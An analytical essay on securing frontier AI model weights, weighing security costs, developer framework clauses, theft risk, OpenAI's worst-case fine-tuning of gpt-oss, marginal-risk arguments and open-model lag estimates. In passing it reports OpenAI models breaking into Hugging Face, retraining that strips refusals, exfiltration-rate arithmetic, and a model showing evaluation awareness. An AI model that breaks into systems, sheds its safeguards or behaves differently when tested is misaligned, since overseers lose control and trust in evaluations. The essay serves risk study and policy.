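Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI gives a figure for the cost of weight security in its framework. Google repeatedly refers to the cost to innovation, by which it seems to mean slower research. Its level 3 may include measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, so a researcher who could once start an experiment in a minute might have to wait for a colleague to approve it. In a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments, these delays could cost more than the guards and the hardware.

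In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one person quoted in a report published by The Indian Express. That is a large diversion for a company competing with other developers, but the report gives no headcount or duration. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so some of the work may have been meant to contain models rather than prevent theft. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company invests heavily in security but gave no figure.

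Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. The monitoring tracks what models do and does not guard their weights, but the figure shows that a leading developer will accept substantial overhead for a precaution after an embarrassing incident.

Without real figures, the best one can do is work out what would have to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong security costs $500 million a year and lowers the chance of theft from 30 percent to 10. By the formula for when security pays, the stolen model would have to add at least $2.5 billion in expected harm beyond what public models already make possible:

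$500 million ÷ 0.20 = $2.5 billion.

If the harm is a $200 billion catastrophe, which is towards the lower end of what OpenAI counts as severe, a theft would only have to raise its probability by 1.25 percentage points. A theft could easily do that if the model has a dangerous ability that no public model has, but would otherwise be very unlikely to.

The calculation counts harm to everyone, but the company pays the whole bill. A developer that considers only its own losses will buy less security than the public would want. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by The Indian Express, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. Employees had raised similar complaints since before ChatGPT, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. So a developer that calls security costly may already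 be paying for it or may have put off the expense.

### When a rival's release lowers the promise

Google's framework includes nearly the same objection. Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security for a model that has no "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker protection, on the grounds that higher security would then have limited marginal benefit.

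Suppose Google has a closed model that could help with a biological weapon, and guards it at level 2+. Another company then publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Anyone can now download that ability, so stealing Google's model would add little to the harm people can already do without stealing anything. Google may therefore decide that its model needs less security than it had promised, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

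This is sensible for misuse. But the clause also applies to the thresholds for AI research, and its effect depends on whether two models are judged "meaningfully different". Google makes that judgment itself, and might rely on general test scores, which can hide the difference that matters, as in the example of the ten-step weapon.

Google DeepMind's clause on weight security does not exclude Google's own releases. Its guidance on deploying models to the public gives the example of a comparable "non-Google" model, but the passage on weight security refers only to other publicly available models. Read literally, that passage would allow a Gemma model to justify weaker security for a Gemini model of the same ability. That would be logical, and it would fully concede, for those two models, that Google's open release undercuts the case for costly security. Google can also set aside the recommended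 security level if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks, so its framework does not rule out publishing a model that has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI attaches more conditions to its version. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but only after rigorously confirming what happened and publicly acknowledging the change. It must also find that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI wrote this last condition to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does little to preserve protection against theft when the other developer has published its weights, since any security is more protective than none. In that case, the requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase has to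 limit the reduction.

OpenAI does not say whether the clause covers security controls or only measures such as refusals and monitoring. The clause uses the word "safeguards", which elsewhere in the framework refers to both. The clause also refers to "another" developer, so OpenAI could not invoke it on the basis of its own model, gpt-oss.

Meta's 2025 framework similarly placed a model at its highest threshold only if the model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. A model would not meet that test if somebody else had already published one that could do the same. Legislators have written related exemptions into law, so a company's judgement about its rivals can affect its legal duties.

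Anthropic makes some of its security promises depend on rivals in a different way. It will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, but it will not commit alone to the security it recommends for the industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's previous policy presented some of these recommendations as the company's own commitments. Anthropic has no open models, so its conditional promises suggest that competition would put pressure on security commitments even if nobody published weights.

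Google goes further and writes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if all frontier developers apply them. To see why, suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the chance falls only to 61 percent. If all five do so, it falls to 23 percent. If one of them publishes its weights, a thief can get the same dangerous capabilities however well the others protect their weights.

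But the calculation assumes that all five models are equally dangerous. If only one developer's model has some ability, that developer gets the full benefit of securing it, even if no one else follows. Google's claim therefore holds only for abilities that several companies' models share. The leader has the least excuse for waiting, and its newest model is the one it says it must protect.

### The argument that thieves will succeed anyway

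When Meta published its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg used the risk of theft to argue for open release. He wrote in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that America's adversaries are very good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were far from making such theft difficult. If every model were closed, he expected that a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without. He concluded that closing models would disadvantage America and its allies without keeping the models from China.

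In terms of the formula, Zuckerberg was claiming that Δp, the reduction in the chance of theft, is close to zero. This goes further than the objection about open releases, because if security cannot keep a closed model secret, it does not matter how far ahead of the published models it is. The argument would apply to Meta's best model as much as to anyone else's.

His premise has some support. The Indian Express reported that the OpenAI employees who complained about security believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. They meant technical information in general, not only weights, but a company careless with one may be careless with the other. RAND's view of level 5 also suggests that a top state agency that prioritizes a particular model will probably get it.

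The conclusion does not follow, because "adversaries" covers everyone from an amateur hacker to a state with a thousand specialists. Security that fails against the state can still stop amateurs and criminal syndicates. It also forces the state to spend more money, use better people and take a greater risk of discovery. If an agency has to commit its best team to one laboratory for a year, it has fewer people available to target others.

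Delaying a theft also helps, because a model loses value as better ones appear. Copying Muse Spark's 816 gigabytes out over a network at 100 megabits per second would take about 18 hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabit per second, the same copy would take 76 days, during which somebody might notice. That is longer than the roughly two months Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed. OpenAI says it restricts outgoing traffic by default where its models run. Limits on traffic don't stop an employee from taking the weights on a thumb drive. To prevent that, a company needs locked rooms, searches and a rule that colleagues must approve access.

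A thief who wants to stay at the frontier also has to succeed repeatedly. With a 90 percent chance of stealing each generation of a model, the thief has a 66 percent chance of getting four in a row. If the chance for each is 50 percent, that falls to 6 percent. Even mediocre security can therefore make it hard for a state to base its AI programme on theft, though one successful theft may be enough for a group that wants a weapon.

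OpenAI's work on distillation loosely suggests that a weakness that looks impossible to fix may only be one that nobody has worked hard on. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, attackers' average success at extracting a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to 0.2 percent after it improved its safeguards. The comparison is limited because extracting text from a model over the internet is a different problem from stealing its weights, and OpenAI tested against simulated attackers rather than a foreign intelligence service.

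Zuckerberg's stronger argument was that keeping models closed hurts honest users who want to run a model privately or alter it. This harm remains even if security works perfectly. It is a reason to publish models whose misuse would be tolerable, but it does not show that guarding the others is futile.

Meta no longer acts as though theft were inevitable. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, it described security as "more important than ever". In a long essay in August 2026, Zuckerberg argued for openness again, but on other grounds. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that he objected to a handful of companies controlling powerful AI and presented open American models as the answer to Chinese ones.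 Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied Washington for help against rivals copying their models through distillation.

Meta still withholds the weights of Muse Wonder, its strongest line. By Zuckerberg's 2024 reasoning, China will get them anyway, so Meta is only keeping them from American universities and start-ups. Meta may simply want the revenue. If it is also withholding them for safety, it must now believe that security works at least some of the time.

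## How a developer decides that a model is safe to publish

A developer can publish some weights and pay to guard others without contradicting itself if it uses one threshold for both decisions. Let T be the level of dangerous ability at which its safety framework demands strong weight security. Let c* be the most dangerous ability that a skilled attacker could get out of a model's weights, including by retraining them. The developer publishes a model only if

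c* < T

and guards any model for which c* reaches T. Every model that is expensive to guard then has a dangerous ability that none of the developer's published models has, even after an attacker has worked on them. The two models might still be close, with one just under T and the other just over it. But if the developer has put T where severe harm becomes possible, a small difference at that point is worth paying for.

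The rule has to use c* because the model's behaviour on the day of release is a poor guide to what it will do later. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough retraining will undo the safeguards of any model. A developer can only make this laborious. People have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

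### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI applied something close to this rule before it published gpt-oss-120b. Other developers had been estimating the danger of their open models by measuring how often the models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore retrained copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable of harm as possible.

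In the model card, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. This question applies the rule above, with High as T. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. The answer depends on what rivals have already published.

The imagined attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not have trained such a model from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 processors to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. So an attacker with a seven-figure budget might be able to afford the final training run, and would mainly lack the know-how and the money for failed attempts. The team also used OpenAI's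 own training systems, which are better than most attackers could get.

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero while the model's general abilities held up, so its refusal training offers no protection against an attacker who can retrain it. OpenAI then trained one copy further for biology, with web access, and another for breaking into computer systems.

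Wallace and colleagues did not do the same for AI self-improvement, the remaining area in OpenAI's framework. They judged that the model was far from the High level there and that a little extra training would not change this. OpenAI ran only its usual tests of research and programming skill, on the released model and on a copy that did not refuse. Omitting the further test was probably harmless for gpt-oss, but a developer could not omit it for a much stronger model, because theft is most worrying when the stolen model can help build better ones.

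### The biology results

Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon. The table gives human experts' scores and how the retrained gpt-oss-120b compared.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge of how a biological threat is made | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Facts known mainly to people in the field | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
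| ProtocolQA | Finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The retrained model knew a great deal, but it was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's finding that it stayed below High in biology depends heavily on this weakness. As with the ten-step weapon, someone who has read everything can still get stuck in the laboratory. OpenAI tested this skill with TroubleshootingBench, which it wrote with scientists who supplied procedures from their own work that nobody could look up. The questions are hard for experts too, and even a biologist who did better than most of the 12 tested got only about a third right.

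OpenAI also compared the retrained copy with o3, one of its leading closed models, which it had judged to be below High. The copy scored one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on the other tests in the table. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss. In biology, then, the company published the weights of a model below its threshold and withheld those of a model it treated as above it, as the rule requires.

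But the version of o3 in this comparison had its refusals removed without getting the extra training in biology. The result shows that a retrained gpt-oss was roughly no better than o3, but it does not show that a stolen o3 would stay below High after a thief retrained it. To apply the rule evenly, a developer has to run the worst-case test on the models it keeps as well as on those it publishes.

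The other comparison was with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, although its lead on several tests was small or within the margin of error. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead both before and after retraining. The comparison favours gpt-oss because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models.

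SecureBio compared the retrained gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1 and found that gpt-oss generally did better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, OpenAI ran follow-up comparisons. It concluded that both models were competitive with its retrained model, and that publishing gpt-oss would therefore not significantly advance the field. This conclusion depended partly on what two rivals released during the study, and the same model might have counted as an advance a few weeks earlier.

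Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risks, while OpenAI concluded in the model card that a significant advance was unlikely. Both are right, since Wallace and colleagues wrote in one sentence that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" and that it does not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI decided that the possible added risk was small enough to accept.

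OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini raises doubt about the argument that a purpose-built model can be safer because its developer kept hazardous material out of the training data. OpenAI had filtered the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had helped, the team chose o4-mini for comparison because it scores about the same on general tests but had trained on the full amount. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering substantially reduced what models knew about biological risks, and suggest that it works better when developers remove whole fields of science. Filtering may therefore work, but a developer can't assume that it has worked on a particular model without testing it.

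### The cybersecurity results

To test hacking ability, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. It trained a copy of the model on 264 easier challenges and tested it on professional ones. The training barely helped, and OpenAI reports that the copy scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional set. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks, and none of the models could complete an attack on any of them unaided.

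An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this helps by fitting a curve of the form

chance of success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where n = k<sup>α</sup>.

Here p is the chance that a single try works, and α reflects how often the tries fail for the same reason. In an invented case where p is 10 percent, twelve independent tries (α = 1) give a 72 percent chance of success. If α is 0.5, twelve tries are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and the chance falls to 31 percent. For gpt-oss, the team estimated that solving 75 percent of the professional challenges would take 367 tries at each. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many tries, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

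The training helped so little partly because the model had no refusals on these tasks to remove. It failed mostly through general errors, such as misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches. People may later correct some of these faults with software built around the same weights, which makes the result less reassuring over time. The researchers tried only simple software of this kind, and cite studies in which more elaborate software worked better. A worst-case test estimates what attackers can do with current methods, but the weights stay in circulation after the methods improve. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone at more than three million a month.

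### Who checked the result

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even a retrained gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details about the training data, and an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

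The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent. For instance, it added training data on fixing laboratory procedures and created a new test of that skill. It rejected an urgent recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds. The reviewers wanted the test dropped because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. The decision mattered because ProtocolQA is one of the two tests in the table on which the model fell clearly short of experts, though the model also fell short on the new test.

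Outsiders influenced the method, and SecureBio ran its own tests, but OpenAI did the retraining and decided whether to publish the model. A company that wants to publish a model has a reason not to try too hard to make it dangerous. The best answer to this concern is that OpenAI described its method in enough detail for others to criticise it.

### What Google and Meta publish

There is much less evidence about Google's open models. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's 2024 report on the first Gemma models as an example of judging harm by how often the released version refuses. It is unclear whether Google has retrained any later Gemma model for harmful tasks before publishing it. Even if Google ran a good test, its framework would allow exceptions to the rule.

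Meta assesses its open models but tells the public little about how. The Indian Express reports that Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer against the standards for open-weight models in its safety framework. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model's information page, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk "Moderate or lower". Readers can't tell from the rating alone whether it applies to Glimmer as released or to Glimmer after an attacker has retrained it.

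The same question matters more for Muse Spark Open, a far larger model that had been Meta's latest only two months earlier. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta says the model passed release criteria drawn from the company's framework. Meta's extra safety training protects ordinary users and may slow careless attackers. But if that training mainly teaches the model to refuse, it is the kind that OpenAI's researchers removed almost completely from gpt-oss. If the release criteria include a worst-case test, Meta could settle the question by publishing the results.

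A model's good behaviour in a closed product does not show that its weights are safe to publish. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the original Muse Spark complied with fewer requests for help with cyberattacks than comparable models did. This is useful to know about a model that runs on Meta's servers, but it measures willingness, which retraining can change. The report also mentions that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found a higher rate of "evaluation awareness", or signs that a model recognises a test, in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer learns even less from testing the released version.

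According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. "Most advanced" only ranks Meta's models against each other, but a rule for deciding which models are safe to publish needs a fixed level of danger. The ranking alone would keep Meta's best model closed even if it were harmless, and would let Meta publish its second-best model even if it were dangerous.

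### Marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with other open models estimates marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Safety researchers and defenders of open models both use the idea. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, refusing to publish another doesn't reduce what attackers can do, and it gives honest users one fewer choice.

This reply is strong when the models are equivalent, but equivalence is hard to establish. The models must match on the harmful ability in question after retraining, not just on general test scores. Wallace and colleagues add that two models with equal scores might differ in how easily people can retrain or run them, or in how often they produce made-up information. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to agree on. OpenAI's baseline changed during its own study.

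AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary published weeks after gpt-oss, puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Other people can also help prevent a catastrophe. For example, companies that sell dangerous materials could refuse suspicious customers. In August 2025, the writer saw little evidence that open models had materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

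Zhang quotes the opposite worry from David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A developer with a closed model can tolerate some of this doubt because it can add safeguards later, but one that publishes the weights has to resolve the doubt beforehand or accept it permanently. The commentary is mainly about what governments should forbid, and its writer would accept independent tests before release and a documented decision. A developer could therefore agree with all of it and still apply a strict rule to its own models.

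### How small steps cross a threshold

Marginal risk is a troublesome standard because every release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 70 and the best public model scores 58. Four developers each consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than five points above the best model already public.

| Release | Best public score before | New score | Increase | Allowed by the five-point rule | Below 70 |
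|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 62 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 62 | 66 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 66 | 69 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 69 | 73 | 4 | Yes | No |

The five-point rule would have stopped one developer from going from 58 to 73 in a single release. But it allows the same increase across four releases, and each developer can truthfully say that they added little.

Imprecise tests make this worse. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their scores are uncertain by several percentage points. With that much uncertainty, each model in the table could look "comparable" to the one before it, even though the last scores 15 points higher than what the public had at the start.

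The researchers warn that a series of open releases could raise the frontier to High or Critical without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's two questions cover both. The comparison with other open models would have allowed release D, but the High threshold would have blocked it.

The threshold reliably limits releases only while it stays fixed. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards, under certain conditions, after another developer has released a High model without comparable safeguards. If D's developer ignored the threshold, OpenAI could argue that releasing its own model at 73 would add nothing to what was already public, and it might be right about that release. The reply about existing equivalents therefore covers only releases that match what is already public. A release that goes slightly further raises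 the level, so the objection about small steps still applies to it.

### A wider margin for open models

In November 2026 Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own GLM models, co-wrote a stricter framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Nobody can screen or cut off the people who run downloaded weights, so the same level of dangerous ability will lead to more harm.

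Developers also consider who can use a model. A release reaches ordinary users, skilled programmers, professional teams and organisations as well equipped as a developer. It takes only one professional team to strip out the safeguards and post the result for anyone to download, so the fact that few people could retrain a model does not make it safe.

In symbols, the proposal replaces c* < T with

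c* + m < T,

where m is a safety margin. Tse and colleagues do not give a figure for m. They also apply the margin to the ability of the model as released, so a developer that has measured the retrained model has already covered part of it. The rest has to allow for attackers who do better than the testers did, or who get better tools later. OpenAI had some margin with gpt-oss, since the retrained copy was at or below the level of o3 and o3 was itself below High, but it did not say how large the margin was.

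The proposal sorts models into zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model if the risk stays acceptable even in versions that others have retrained. It should release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then customers could use it over the internet, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing in stages gives a developer a chance to notice a problem before it publishes the weights, but that last stage is as irreversible as any other release of weights.

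Tse and colleagues also consider how well society can withstand misuse. With better computer security, or checks by companies that make DNA to order, a model that is too dangerous to publish today could be acceptable next year. This gives a developer a good reason to publish a former flagship after a delay, if people use the delay to prepare. A two-month delay, as with Muse Spark 1.2, leaves little time to prepare.

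Parts of the proposal are loose. It asks developers to weigh everything together in a "holistic judgment", which makes it easy for a developer that is eager to publish to justify doing so. The amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones, and models well below them get lighter checks. Because this baseline also moves, an open model with the same dangerous ability would qualify for lighter checks as closed models improve. The proposal does include fixed red lines meant to catch such a model, and it asks developers to review periodically whether a run of small increases calls for a different threshold. It leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. It therefore barely covers AI that speeds up AI research, for which Google recommends its highest levels of weight security.

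The argument for a wider margin also applies to theft, since a stolen model runs without the developer's filters and monitoring too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer refuses to publish any model above 60 but its framework requires strong security only from 70. It would keep a model at 65 closed but without strong security, and a thief could post the weights online even though the developer had judged their release too dangerous. A developer that widens its margin for publishing therefore has a reason to lower its threshold for strong security too, unless it thinks theft is unlikely or expects a thief to keep the weights private.

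## What a thief would gain beyond the published models

Someone who steals a model gains only its advantages over the best open-weight model they could have downloaded for free, whichever company released it. A developer's own releases therefore make theft less rewarding only if they are better than other companies' open-weight models.

The earlier inequality can show this with two additions. The version below is a sketch made for this argument and comes from no developer or study. Security is worth its cost when

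Δp × (M + R) > C.

As before, Δp is the fall in the chance of theft and C is the cost. M is the misuse that the stolen model adds to what public models already allow, and R is every other loss from the theft, such as lost sales. M depends on the distance between the stolen model, at level s, and the best open one. If the developer's own best open model is at level d and the best from anyone else is at level r, that distance is

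s − max(d, r).

Without the developer's release, the distance would be s − r. The release therefore shortens the distance by d − r if d is higher than r, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Outsiders know very little about Δp. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI has trained its staff with the scenario of a spy who befriends an employee at a playground, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, said of the engineer arrested at OpenAI that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he was guessing about spying in general, not about weights. M is easier to study because anyone can test the published models.

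### Taking the developers' own releases away

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. At the end of September 2026, the best closed model on the index, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, claimed a score of 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro and said this put it ahead of the other open models. By these figures, the gap between the two models was 11.7 points.

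If Xiaomi really had the best open model, the distance would still be 11.7 points even if Google, OpenAI and Meta had never released Gemma, gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer. A Meta release scoring 50 would have cut the distance by 3.7 points, to 8, while one scoring 44 would have left it unchanged.

Newer figures, which don't depend on Xiaomi's claim, support the same conclusion. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a related Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323. Without any of the American open models, including Muse Spark Open, the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the best open model would still be 31 points.

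The companies' published models should all be removed together, because if two companies publish equally good models, well above the rest, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make no difference, even though withdrawing both would. In December, withdrawing all the American companies' models together would still have made no difference.

The fair comparison for gpt-oss is with the models of August 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a combined score called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

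| Model | Weights | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| o3 | Closed | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 16 April 2025 | 146.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | Open | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | Open | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 |

On this index, a thief who stole o3 that summer would have gained very little over Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss did not shrink that gain, because gpt-oss scored below Qwen3, although their error ranges overlap and the order is uncertain. The table also casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss nearly matches o4-mini. Epoch AI puts those two models six points apart and finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about five months of progress.

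Deleting a published model's row from the table doesn't remove its influence on other companies' models. Those companies can study its design and train on its outputs, so some of the Chinese models might be weaker today if American developers had never published anything.

### Why an overall score is a poor guide to danger

For misuse, the formula should use levels of a particular dangerous ability, because a general index averages many tests, most of which are unrelated to weapons or hacking.

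gpt-oss shows how much this can matter. It is five points below Qwen3 on Epoch's index, but in OpenAI's biology tests the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than Qwen3, which OpenAI had not retrained. The general index suggests that the release gave attackers nothing new, while the biology tests suggest that it may have given them a little.

How much a thief would gain by stealing a closed model can depend on which hacking test is used. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports results from Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open model GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, where a model has to find and confirm flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8, so by that measure a thief has no reason to steal Mythos 5. But on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn flaws in hardened software into working attacks, Mythos 5 led by almost 24 points, scoring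 78.0 to GLM-5.3's 54.4.

ExploitBench is probably the better guide because it follows an attack further. According to The Decoder, it uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and records how far a model gets in exploiting each. When the British and American governments' testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. CAISI, the American institute, scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent, still the best of any open model at the time.

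### How far behind the open models are

The gap between open and closed models can also be measured in time, as how long ago the best closed model was at the level of today's best open model. Epoch measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them.

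The average lag was four months, but this counts an open model as caught up if it wins in 5 percent of resamples, when it is probably still weaker. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. If scores rise 14 points a year, the average gap of 8 points also comes to nearly seven months. Epoch says the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. A developer deciding how much security to buy should therefore lean towards the longer estimates.

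In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated how far open models lag the frontier only in hacking. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test single skills. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it didn't try hard to get the most out of the open models.

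Several groups measured Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and the result depended on the test. The Artificial Analysis index figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and the other new figures come from CAISI.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
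| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, also examined GLM-5.2. The Next Web covered its report under the headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The first half overstates the result, since GLM-5.2 is at least three months behind the frontier on every measurement in the table.

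Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 was still 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The lag is similar in some areas that have little to do with danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

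### What three to six months are worth

Suppose a thief copies a model on the day of its launch and needs one month to put it to use. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the thief has 3 to 6 months with a model that nobody can download.

In the earlier invented example, strong security paid for itself only if a theft would cause at least $2.5 billion in losses. If all the losses came from misuse, the stolen model would have to cause about $830 million of extra harm a month over three months, or $420 million a month over six. Ordinary fraud by one gang is unlikely to do that much harm.

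Slowing a theft also shortens the thief's lead. In the earlier example, copying a model the size of Muse Spark at one megabit per second took 76 days. Subtracting those two and a half months from the lead leaves between half a month and three and a half months.

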